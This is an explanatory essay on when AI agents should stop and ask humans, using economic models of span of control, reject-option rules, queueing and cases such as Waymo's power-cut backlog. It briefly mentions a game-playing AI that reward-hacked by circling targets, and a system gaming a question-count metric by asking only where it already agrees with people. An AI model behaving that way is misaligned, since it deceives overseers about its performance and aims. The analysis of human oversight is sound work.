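The 30 problems that only the machine can solve never reach the person. This is harmless in the model, because a machine that attempts a problem always finds out whether it has solved it. A real agent can be wrong about that, and a supervisor who can't solve the problem herself will have trouble noticing. A supervisor is therefore least able to check an agent on the problems where it is most useful.

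### When someone has to check the answers

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) models this problem in a single firm. The AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and only someone who knows the subject can spot them, so the firm has a person check everything the AI produces. Workers pass the problems they can't solve to experts, who know everything in the basic version of the model. The firm can use AI at either level, to do people's work or to help them do it.

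If AI does the workers' routine tasks, the workers check the AI's work instead. They must know at least as much as the AI, so the firm hires fewer workers and requires them to know more. Xu and colleagues think this fits recent evidence that junior employment has fallen in firms and occupations that use a lot of generative AI, while senior employment has held steady.

If AI answers workers' questions in place of the experts, the firm hires workers who know less, because getting an answer has become cheaper. One might expect each expert to be able to serve more workers, but at first the opposite happens. With the wages and times from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, it works as follows:

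1. Before the firm adopts AI, workers solve 65% of problems alone. Experts spend 0.8 of a day on each of the others, so one expert can serve about 3.6 workers.
2. The firm adopts an AI that can answer questions about the easier half of all problems and gets one answer in ten wrong. An expert takes 0.3 of a day to check each answer and 0.8 of a day to put right a wrong one, which averages 0.38 of a day for every question the AI answers.
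3. Since an AI answer takes up less than half as much expert time as a consultation, the firm saves on wages by hiring workers who can solve only 31% of problems alone. The AI answers another 19%, and the remaining 50% still go to the experts.
4. Experts now spend more time on each problem that comes in, 0.47 of a day on average instead of 0.28. One expert can serve only about 2.1 workers.

The firm still gains slightly, because it saves more on workers' wages than it spends on extra experts. As the AI improves, experts have fewer questions to answer and the span of control widens again. In this example, though, the AI has to cover about 96% of all problems before the span returns to its original width. Xu and colleagues find that the span narrows at first and widens later in all four of their arrangements. They warn firms against removing senior staff early, when checking and exceptions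 may take more of those employees' time.

Checking also limits how many cases one person can cover in an hour. Suppose a person spends six minutes on each question, as before, and another 36 seconds checking each case that the agents settled alone. That person can cover about 53 cases an hour when agents settle 90% alone, 69 at 95% and 92 at 99%. Without checking, the figures were 100, 200 and 1,000. However good the agents become, one person can't cover more than 100 cases an hour, because checking 100 answers takes the whole hour.

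Xu and colleagues assume that checking catches every error, and they leave to later work the possibility that people who check AI output become complacent. They also take wages as given, so their results describe what one firm would do, not what would happen across a whole labour market.

### From wages to oversight

All three models are about wages, jobs and the shape of firms, and their results hold only under their assumptions. None was built to show how people can keep AI agents under control. The parts that count human time apply fairly well to that problem, because handling an exception takes a person's time whether the goal is to protect profits or prevent harm. The conclusions about which arrangement is best are much less likely to apply.

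In both models by Ide and Talamàs, the best arrangement leaves many agents working with no supervisor, mainly because a failure wastes only the time spent on it, as in Garicano's model. This can change quickly if failures can do damage. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten is worth running alone only if the average failure costs less than nine times what a success earns. A wrongly formatted report would easily pass that test, but a deleted customer database probably wouldn't.

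These models also leave out permission. Garicano describes their hierarchies as reflecting "knowledge, not power", so a worker who knows the answer never has to ask. By contrast, under the human oversight principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

This sets another limit on how many cases an hour of human time can cover. If 3% of cases need a person's approval however capable the agent is, and each approval takes six minutes, one hour covers at most about 330 cases. Only a change in the rules can raise that figure. The same principle allows developers to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. In the models, by contrast, a worker's right to act alone depends only on whether they can solve the problem.

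The models also assume that the supervisor's attention goes where it should, because either a worker asks for it or the firm requires a check. Foster treats this as an open problem. His supervisor has to choose which of many agents to look at, including those that haven't asked for anything, and may trust a fallible agent too much or a reliable one too little.

The finding that output is higher with autonomous AI doesn't measure how much oversight reduces output. Ide and Talamàs compare agents that can only give advice with agents that can do everything a person with the same knowledge could do. A rule that lets an agent do the work but makes it ask before deleting anything falls between the two. They note that most AI applications do too, and expect the effects in practice to be somewhere in between. How much such a rule would reduce output depends on how often the agent has to ask and how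 long each answer takes.

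## When should an agent stop and ask?

When an agent should stop and ask depends on what it lacks and on how much a wrong guess would cost.

### Four things an agent may lack

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to order 40 chairs for a new office. The agent could encounter any of the four kinds of exception.

| What is missing | Example | Who can supply it | Would a more capable agent still have to ask? |
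|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The agent can't read a supplier's scanned price list | A more capable system, or a person who can read the list | No |
| A fact | It doesn't know whether the building has a goods lift | Anyone who knows, or a record that the agent can find | Only if it can't find a record |
| Preference | Chairs cost $90 each with delivery in six weeks, or $140 with delivery in one | The manager | Usually, unless she has shown her preference before |
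| Permission | The order comes to more than the agent may spend | Whoever has the authority to approve it | Yes |

Garicano's model covers cases where the agent lacks ability. It also fits cases where the agent lacks facts fairly well, although the agent can often get those from a record instead of a person. It doesn't fit cases where the agent doesn't know someone's preferences. A purchasing director may know far more about chairs than the office manager, but that won't tell him whether she would rather wait five more weeks or spend another $2,000. Only she can answer that, and she may not know until the agent asks.

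*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents waiting for an answer from the same person. One is writing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone determines when each day starts and ends. The other is programming a checkout and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both tasks are underspecified, meaning the instructions leave open something that affects whether the result is right. Each agent could write working code for whichever answer it gets, so being a better programmer wouldn't help.

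Passing such a question to a stronger AI system may even do harm. The stronger system can pick a time zone and give good reasons for it, but it is still guessing what the business wants, and the coding agent may then treat the matter as settled.

Permission differs from the other three because being right isn't enough. An agent may be 99% sure that the manager's boss would approve an order above its spending limit. It should still ask, because the company set the limit so that such orders would not depend on the agent's own estimate.

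### Why instructions leave gaps

Better instructions would prevent some of these questions, but not all of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why by comparing AI design to contract writing. An ideal contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance, but economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. For example, two parties who sign a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, even though the contract doesn't list these exceptions.

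People fail to foresee some circumstances and can't describe others clearly enough for a court to check. Even the foreseeable ones take time to think through, so a sensible person leaves some gaps on purpose. Suppose the office manager can foresee 50 questions about the chair order, each with a 4% chance of coming up and each taking her two minutes to decide. Settling them all in advance would take 100 minutes. If she waits, she can expect about two questions, which would take ten minutes in total at five minutes each.

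Waiting to decide can be better even when writing instructions in advance would take no effort. In what economists call planned renegotiation, the parties leave a term open because they expect to know more later. For example, a manager can choose more sensibly between price and speed once the agent has found out which chairs are on sale.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this reasoning to reward functions, the scores that developers train some AI systems to maximise. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A user's instructions to an agent have the same weakness, because the user has only partly foreseen the circumstances in which the agent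 will follow them.

Human workers manage with incomplete contracts without constantly asking questions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. A vase stands in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because law and custom add an implied term. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

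A fixed list of norms would not be enough for the robot either, since the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter unless the patients believe it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms around them, much as the human worker does. They offer this as a research proposal and report no tests of it.

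An agent with good common sense can fill many gaps without asking. It needs to ask the person only when common sense allows more than one answer and the choice matters.

### The asking threshold

Let e be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and A the cost of asking. Guessing costs e × L on average, and asking costs A. The agent should therefore ask when

e × L > A, or equivalently e > A / L.

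If a question takes five minutes of the person's time and a wrong guess means 60 minutes of rework, the agent should ask whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 5/60, or 8.3%. If a wrong guess means 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of rework, the threshold falls to 0.2%. An agent with a 5% chance of being wrong should therefore guess in the first case, where guessing leads to three minutes of rework on average, and ask in the second, where it leads to two hours.

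So whether an agent should ask depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on how unsure it is. An agent choosing between two file formats may have a 50% chance of picking the wrong one, but if converting the file takes four minutes, guessing wastes only two minutes on average. An agent that is 99% sure it has found the right customer database should still ask before wiping it.

The burden of asking includes the time the person needs to remember the task and then get back to other work, and any losses caused by the agent's waiting. The loss from a wrong guess stays at 60 minutes only if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be fixed in that time. A sales report that uses the wrong time zone might mislead the company for months.

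The rule also assumes the person's answer is correct. Suppose people give a wrong answer with probability d, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a wrong guess by the agent. The expected loss from asking is then A + d × L, and the threshold becomes A/L + d. If people are wrong 3% of the time, the threshold rises from 8.3% to 11.3% in the 60-minute case. In the 40-hour case it rises from 0.2% to 3.2%, about fifteen times as high. When mistakes do a lot of harm, the reliability of the person's answer therefore matters much more than the time they take to give it.

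### From rejecting to asking

The rule is much older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an input, which researchers call a reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule in a form where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. The system should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it must be more than 80% sure. Here c equals A/L above, so the agent must be more than 91.7% sure when 60 minutes are at stake and more than 99.8% sure when 40 hours are.

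The original rule uses the same penalty every time an agent declines. An agent's tasks vary too much for that, because a five-minute question is worth asking to avoid losing a week of work but not to avoid a typing error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the penalty varies from case to case.

A system can follow Chow's rule without knowing its exact probability of being right. If the threshold is 80%, it should act whether that probability is 88% or 96%. Its estimates only have to be accurate near the threshold, but that may be hard when the threshold is 99.8%, because the system must then tell 99.7% from 99.9%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice.

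*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a system to decline a case. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data. In ambiguity rejection, the system can't work out the right answer, sometimes because the information it has doesn't determine one. More training data can help with a novel case, but it can't supply information that is missing from the input. The distinction matches the difference between lacking an ability and not knowing what the person prefers. As agents become more capable, they should ask fewer questions about how to do things, but they will still need to ask what the person wants.

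Hendrickx and colleagues also describe three places to put the decision to decline a case. A separate filter can screen the case before the main system runs, a check can examine the main system's output, or a single system can both do the task and decide when to decline. A filter is easy to add and avoids running the main system on cases it declines, but it usually catches only novel cases because it has no information about where the main system goes wrong. For an agent, a filter that reads the instructions before work starts would miss a choice that appears only halfway through, such as the one between cheap chairs and fast delivery.

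Chow's system has to answer or decline, but an assistant can also ask. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email a user opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

Horvitz assigns each option two values between 0 and 1, one for when the user wants the service and one for when the user doesn't. If g is the chance that the user wants it, the expected value of an option is g times the first value plus 1 − g times the second. The values in the table are illustrative.

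| Option | Value if the user wants the service | Value if the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1 | 0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing when g is below 29%, ask when g is between 29% and 89%, and act when g is above 89%. If it couldn't ask, it should act only when g is above 62.5%. Being able to ask therefore prevents some wrong actions and some missed opportunities to help.

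The range in which asking is best depends on how much the user minds being asked. If the user is concentrating on something else and the values of asking fall to 0.7 and 0.5, that range disappears, and the program should act above 62.5% and otherwise leave the user alone. LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the thresholds in its customer-service agents' escalation rules when staff are short.

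Horvitz's program also handled doubt by doing less. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent ordering chairs can prepare the order without sending it. Its guess is no more likely to be right, but a wrong guess does less harm, so the agent can do more before it has to ask.

### Searching before asking

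An agent may also be able to find the answer itself. The office manager's emails about an earlier order may show how long she is willing to wait for delivery. Wang and colleagues work out when an agent should look for a missing requirement, when it should ask, and when it should move on to other work.

In their model, each task lacks one requirement and may include some independent work, such as comparing prices, that the agent can do without it. In each period, the agent can either search once for the requirement or do one unit of independent work. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working until the answer comes. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. The task ends when the agent has the requirement and has finished the independent work. The model assigns a cost to each search, each period the task is unfinished, the interruption when a question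 is sent, and the time the person spends answering.

Suppose that the requirement is in the records with probability p, and that a search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

The numerator is the chance that the requirement is in the records, that k searches miss it and that the next finds it. The denominator is the chance that k searches fail for any reason. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, then to 14%, 8%, 4% and 2% with further failures, because each failure makes it more likely that the requirement isn't in the records.

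An agent with no other work left needs two thresholds, each a number of failed searches. One tells it when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching while it waits for the answer. The agent should keep searching in periods when the person isn't available as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, and w is the cost of each period of delay. The person is available in any period with probability a, so the average wait is 1/a periods. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, η and w are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1. Asking then costs an average of 3, made up of 1 for the person's time and 2 for the delay, so a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 3.3%. With the probabilities above, the agent should stop after five failures.

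The asking threshold also depends on the cost of interrupting the person. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, and keep searching while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if the cost is 3, after three if it is 8 and after six if it is 60. When the cost is very high, the agent keeps searching even past the point at which an agent already waiting for a reply would give up, because a successful search would still avoid the interruption.

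Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner than one without. In their example, a single search settles whether the requirement is in the records, and there is a 50% chance that it is. A search costs 0.1, an interruption, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, and the person is available half the time. The table gives the average total cost of each choice.

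| Independent work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses nothing by searching for an answer. An agent with work left has to put that work off to search, but it can keep working while it waits for a person to answer. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

The saving in this example is tiny, and the best first step changes only if the chance that the records hold the requirement is between 42% and 52.5%. The effect on the number of questions is more general. When Wang and colleagues let agents search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the optimal expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

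The agent with work left asks early partly because it can keep searching and withdraw the question. If it had to stop searching once it asked, it would do better to search first, and the total cost would be 3.60. Allowing withdrawal lowers the total cost to 3.55 but gives the person more questions to answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't judge agents or their interfaces only by how rarely the agents ask. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to seek human input might signal that its aims match the person's, but that a system could exploit a simple count of questions by asking only where the two already agree.

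### When several agents share one person

When several agents have questions for the same person, answering one delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a question's own task alone, such as its urgency, gives the best order for answering the questions in every set of tasks.

In the paper's example, a person is always available and answers one question per period. Task A is urgent, with a penalty of 4 for each period of delay, but a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing requirement. Task B has a penalty of 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance of success. Task C has a penalty of 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply its missing requirement.

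| Waiting tasks | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

Adding C reverses the order in which the person should answer A and B, although neither has changed. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will then need an answer. If the person answers B first while A's agent searches, that agent will probably solve the problem itself, leaving the person free to answer C.

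The best policy must therefore take all the tasks into account, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It estimates the future cost of a set of tasks in two steps:

1. It adds up what each task would cost if it had a person to itself.
2. For every pair of tasks, it adds the extra cost of making the two share one person.

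Both steps use small problems that a computer can solve exactly. Suppose two tasks need only an answer from a person who is available half the time, and each period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent one first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a cost of 2. In each period, the controller compares the possible plans for who searches, works or asks and which question the person answers, and picks the one with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

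An agent considered alone would search only if that was worthwhile for its own task. The pairwise policy also counts the benefit of freeing the person to help someone else when a search succeeds, so agents search more and ask less.

Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their requirement. When no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum. They have no general guarantee for larger sets of tasks where searching is still useful. They offer a test for particular cases, but it takes about as much computing as finding the best policy.

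In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. On average, its cost was 18% lower than under a rule that always asks about the most urgent task and never searches, 29% lower than under a rule that searches once before asking, and 31% lower than under a rule that asks in random order.

Little of this saving came from coordination. A version of the policy that ignored the cost of sharing was only 1.24% above the optimum. With few tasks, nearly all the benefit comes from properly weighing searching against asking for each one. In a separate set of simulations, the saving from coordination grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

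Wang and colleagues also tried the policy with agents running on a language model, gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver within a time limit, but was not told the limit. A search returned six documents, which included the real limit only if the search succeeded. The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and chose the right supplier all 640 times. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in three of the four settings and tied for the lowest in the fourth. Coordination saved most, 11.2%, when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. However, each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely among them. A script played the person, so the trial did not test how real people would cope with the questions.

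The results assume that every answer and every successful search is correct, although real records can be out of date. They also assume that the controller knows the probabilities. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong ones, the average gap was at most 0.74%, but in one case the cost was 10.3% above the optimum. If the controller underestimated how often the person was available, it did worse than the version that ignored sharing. Finally, the results assume that the person becomes available at random and answers one question at a time. Real people often check in and answer several at once, which affects how long questions wait.

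The agents in this model never act on a guess, so it doesn't include the asking threshold, but a simple calculation combines the two. Suppose that asking takes five minutes, and that a search takes the equivalent of half a minute and succeeds with a probability of 40%. Searching first and asking only if that fails takes 0.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.5 minutes on average. If a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes, an agent that can search should therefore guess only if its chance of being wrong is below 5.8%, compared with 8.3% if it could only ask.

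### When an answer becomes a rule

In Garicano's model, no problem comes up twice, so each answer helps with only one case. But questions about preferences often recur. For example, every daily sales report depends on which time zone defines a business day. An agent that stores the answer needs to ask only once, and every other copy of the agent can read it too. If a five-minute answer settles 20 cases, it takes 15 seconds per case.

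Reuse can justify asking early when the basic rule would favour guessing, but mainly if mistakes would stay hidden. Suppose a wrong guess about the time zone would go unnoticed through ten reports, each of which takes 60 minutes to redo. The mistake then takes 600 minutes to fix, and the threshold for asking falls from 8.3% to 0.8%. But if the manager would spot the error in the first report, her correction would teach the agent as much as an answer would, and the threshold would stay at 8.3%.

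An agent can also learn a user's preferences without asking. LookOut kept recording which messages led its user to open the calendar, and how long the user spent reading each one before doing so. It could use these records to improve its guesses about what the user wanted and when to offer help.

An answer lasts only if someone turns it into a rule that other agents will follow. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested *RELIC*, a system in which teams of coding agents turn repeated failures into rules for the whole team. If one agent's changes keep breaking another's code, for example, the team may adopt a rule that a second agent must review such changes. Each rule states what triggers it, who is responsible and what evidence they must provide, and the team can revise or retire it.

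Du and colleagues then gave rules from earlier teams to new agents that had no memory of the original failures. The new agents' software passed 25.4% of the behavioural tests without the rules, 34.6% when the agents received the rules as text, and 41.2% when the system also enforced the rules while they worked. The agents had proposed these rules themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would turn a person's answer into the right rule. It does suggest that lessons from earlier teams can help new agents, and that enforcing a rule works better than only writing it down.

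A stored answer becomes misleading when the reason for it no longer applies. Suppose the office manager chose the expensive chairs because the office was opening in two weeks. An agent that records only "prefers fast delivery" will overpay on the next order, when there is no hurry. If it also records the reason, it can tell that the deadline no longer applies. The worker who avoids the vase would make the same mistake if she learned never to touch a vase and then refused to move one that was blocking medical equipment.

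When an agent reuses an earlier answer, it is guessing that the new case resembles the old one, so it should apply the same threshold for asking to that guess. If there is a 20% chance that the manager's preference has changed and a mistake would lose 60 minutes, relying on the old answer loses 12 minutes on average. Asking again takes five minutes, so the agent should ask.

An agent that uses an answer often can work out roughly when to check it. Suppose there is a chance s that the preference changes between one use and the next, and that nobody notices until the agent asks again. If it asks once every n uses, the average cost per use is about

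A/n + sL(n − 1)/2,

which is lowest when n is the square root of 2A/(sL). With a five-minute question, a 60-minute mistake and a 1% chance of change, the agent should ask again about every four uses. If the chance of change is 0.1%, it should ask about every 13. So even a preference that changes ten times less often lets the agent wait only about three times as long.

An agent should be more careful about generalizing from permissions than from preferences. A boss who approves one order above the spending limit has not approved the next one, even if the agent correctly predicts that she would. The agent may store her approval as a standing rule only if she says it is one, and she may want to set a maximum amount or an end date. If the agent treats a single approval as a general one, it will stop asking about similar orders, and so will every copy that reads the same rule. Without those questions,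 the boss may not notice the change.

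## How many agents can one person answer for?

When an agent stops to ask a question, someone must be free to answer it. Garicano's span of control depends on how often workers ask questions and how long each one takes to answer. If each agent raises an exception every 120 minutes and each exception takes a person six minutes to handle, one person is fully occupied at 120/6 = 20 agents.

This person has no spare time, like the solver with a full team in Garicano's model, and because real questions arrive unevenly, some have to wait.

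### Why questions wait

Beggs's model of hierarchies draws on queueing theory. The simplest queue has one person and questions that arrive at random, independently of one another. Let s be the average time an answer takes, u the share of the person's time that questions take up, and W the average wait before the person gets to a question. The wait follows in three steps:

1. A new question waits for those ahead of it. If there are L of them on average, including the one in hand, W = L × s.
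2. L equals the rate at which questions arrive times how long each one stays, which is W + s.
3. The arrival rate times s is the load, u. So W = u(W + s), which gives W = s × u/(1 − u).

Ten agents together send one person five questions an hour, which take 30 minutes in total to answer. The person's load is 50%, and a question waits six minutes on average. At 16 agents the load is 80% and the average wait is 24 minutes. At 18 agents the load is 90% and the wait is 54 minutes. The last two agents increase the work by only an eighth but more than double the wait, because they halve the person's spare time from 20% to 10%.

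The average also hides some much longer waits. At 16 agents, one question in ten waits more than an hour.

The first step assumes that a half-answered question still has an average of s to go, which is true if answer times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every answer took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long. If nine questions in ten took three minutes and the tenth took 33, the average would still be six minutes, but the average wait at 16 agents would be 39 minutes instead of 24, because every agent behind the long question has to wait for it.

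### When blocked agents stop asking

The formula overstates the wait when agents stop working until they get an answer. It assumes that questions keep coming at the same rate however long the queue gets, but a stopped agent asks nothing more until its question is answered. Queueing textbooks treat this as the machine repair problem, in which one mechanic looks after a fixed number of machines and a broken machine can't break again until the mechanic has fixed it.

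The table compares the two cases. In the second, each agent works for an average of two hours, then asks a question and stays idle until it gets an answer.

| Agents | Average wait if questions keep coming | Average wait if blocked agents stop asking | Agents at work at any moment, if blocked agents stop asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 9.2 |
| 14 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes | 12.6 |
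| 16 | 24 minutes | 10 minutes | 14.2 |
| 18 | 54 minutes | 13 minutes | 15.6 |
| 20 | Grows without limit | 17 minutes | 16.8 |
| 30 | Grows without limit | 56 minutes | 19.8 |

The waits in the third column look manageable even at 20 agents, but the limit of 20 now applies to the number of agents at work, however many there are in total. Going from 20 agents to 30 adds only three agents' worth of work.

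Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two columns. An agent with other work to do, like those in Wang and colleagues' model, keeps working while it waits and may have a second question before it gets an answer to the first.

Both columns also assume that the person is always ready to answer. If the person instead clears the queue, spends an hour on their own work, and then returns to the queue, the average wait in the first version of the model rises by 30 minutes. It is then about 32 minutes with four agents and 36 with ten. Someone who runs only a few agents can therefore shorten the wait more by checking in more often than by running fewer agents.

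### Sharing the queue

Two people who each answer for 16 agents can also shorten the wait by taking questions from one shared queue. The average wait is 24 minutes with separate queues and about 11 with a shared one, although each person is equally busy in both cases. The shared queue keeps one person from sitting idle while questions wait for the other.

Larger groups gain more. Four people sharing 64 agents would cut the wait to about four and a half minutes, and ten people sharing 160 would cut it to just over one minute. Two people could instead keep the 24-minute wait and oversee nearly 36 agents between them, up from 32.

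This works only for questions that either person can answer. If one of them has asked an agent to redesign a web page, her colleague can tell the agent where to find the company's logo but not which layout she prefers.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), according to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. It also stops to clarify a vague request (13%), to get missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval (11%). The first two reasons account for nearly half of all stops, and they mostly concern what this particular user wants. A colleague could settle some of the choices between approaches on technical grounds, so the share that only the user can answer is probably somewhat below half.

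A colleague who can answer a question may first have to find out what the agent was doing. Suppose two colleagues each need 7.5 minutes to answer a question from the other's agents, and each takes half of the other's questions. The average answer then takes 6.75 minutes, which raises their load from 80% to 90%. With a shared queue, the average wait is about 29 minutes, compared with 24 when each answered only their own agents. So pooling helps only if agents explain their work clearly enough for someone unfamiliar with it to answer quickly.

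### What robot operators could manage

Robotics researchers worked on the same problem two decades ago. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

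fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

With two hours of neglect time and six minutes of interaction time, fan-out is 21. Dividing the first by the second gives 20, and the robot the person is attending to adds one.

Experiments found lower limits. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, 8, 12 or 16 at a time. With 16, people did significantly worse on three performance measures and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance falls off above a load of about 70%. For the agents in the example, that would mean 14 per person.

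Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added waiting to the fan-out formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. A drone waits while the operator deals with other drones or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. In a system designed for management by exception, which should keep queues short, the number still fell by 36% because operators lost track of the situation. A 36% cut would reduce a fan-out of 21 to about 13.

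This is so close to 14 partly by luck, since the tasks and methods differ. Supervising missiles and drones also involves time pressure that supervising a spreadsheet agent doesn't. But both results suggest that people reach their limit well before their time runs out. Later robotics research, which Wang and colleagues review, moved on to which robot an operator should help first.

The neglect time of AI agents seems to be growing when measured in actions. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Code had gone from about 10 actions in a row without human input to about 20 in six months. But 20 actions may take only ten minutes, at 30 seconds each. If each interaction then takes two minutes, fan-out is six. If the agent becomes twice as fast, its neglect time halves and fan-out drops to 3.5. The person can answer for fewer agents, but each does twice as much, so the amount of work the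 person can support hardly changes. The number of agents per person is therefore a poor way to compare one year with another.

### When many agents ask at once

Random arrivals are a fair assumption when each agent gets stuck for its own reasons. That condition has failed at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other US cities. Its cars drive themselves but can ask remote staff for advice. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per person, although not every car is on the road at once.

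On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some cars stood waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion.

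No plausible staffing ratio based on average demand would have been enough. If 300 cars send requests within the same minute, 70 people can take 70 of them, and the other 230 cars have to wait.

Much smaller bunches also lengthen waits. In the earlier example of 16 agents and one person, if questions arrive in groups of four, the average wait rises from 24 minutes to 69, with the same number of questions and the same 80% load. If all 16 agents ask at once, the last waits 90 minutes even if the person has nothing else to do.

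Copies of one model are especially likely to ask for help at the same time. They know the same things and have the same threshold for asking, so an event that confuses one will tend to confuse the rest. If 16 taxi drivers came to a dark traffic light, some would drive on while others called the office. Sixteen copies of a model would also differ somewhat, because each car has its own circumstances and view, but their doubts would be far more alike. The workers in Garicano's model also know the same things, but each gets a separate, independent problem.

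Agents can fail together for reasons outside the model. When a shared password expires, all the agents that use it stop, even if different companies made them.

Pooling helps little when everyone's agents stop at once. Two people who share a queue gain because one is usually free when the other is busy, but in this case both are busy. A firm that cuts staff because pooling has shortened its everyday waits will have fewer people on hand for such an event.

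On the other hand, questions with the same cause may have the same answer. If 16 agents ask whether to continue without the expired password, a system that groups the requests can ask the person once, which takes six minutes instead of 96. Waymo did something similar after the power cut. It explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it was updating all its cars with information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the load on staff, but if the shared answer is wrong, every car will make the same mistake.

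### How many agents people run today

Most people who use agents still run them one at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, in the week before 11 June 2026. They recorded the most agents each user ran at once that week, counting two agents as running at once if they worked in separate threads and overlapped by more than 30 seconds.

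About 64% of people with personal accounts and 67% of people with company accounts never ran two agents at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's own staff, only about 11% kept to one agent, and nearly 29% ran five or more at once.

OpenAI is not a typical employer, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. Its staff know the tools well and face no limits on how much they use them. Four of the study's six researchers work there, and the other two were paid contractors. The measure is also a poor guide to queues, because it records a peak and excludes agents that have ended their turn with a question. People may be answering for more agents than it suggests.

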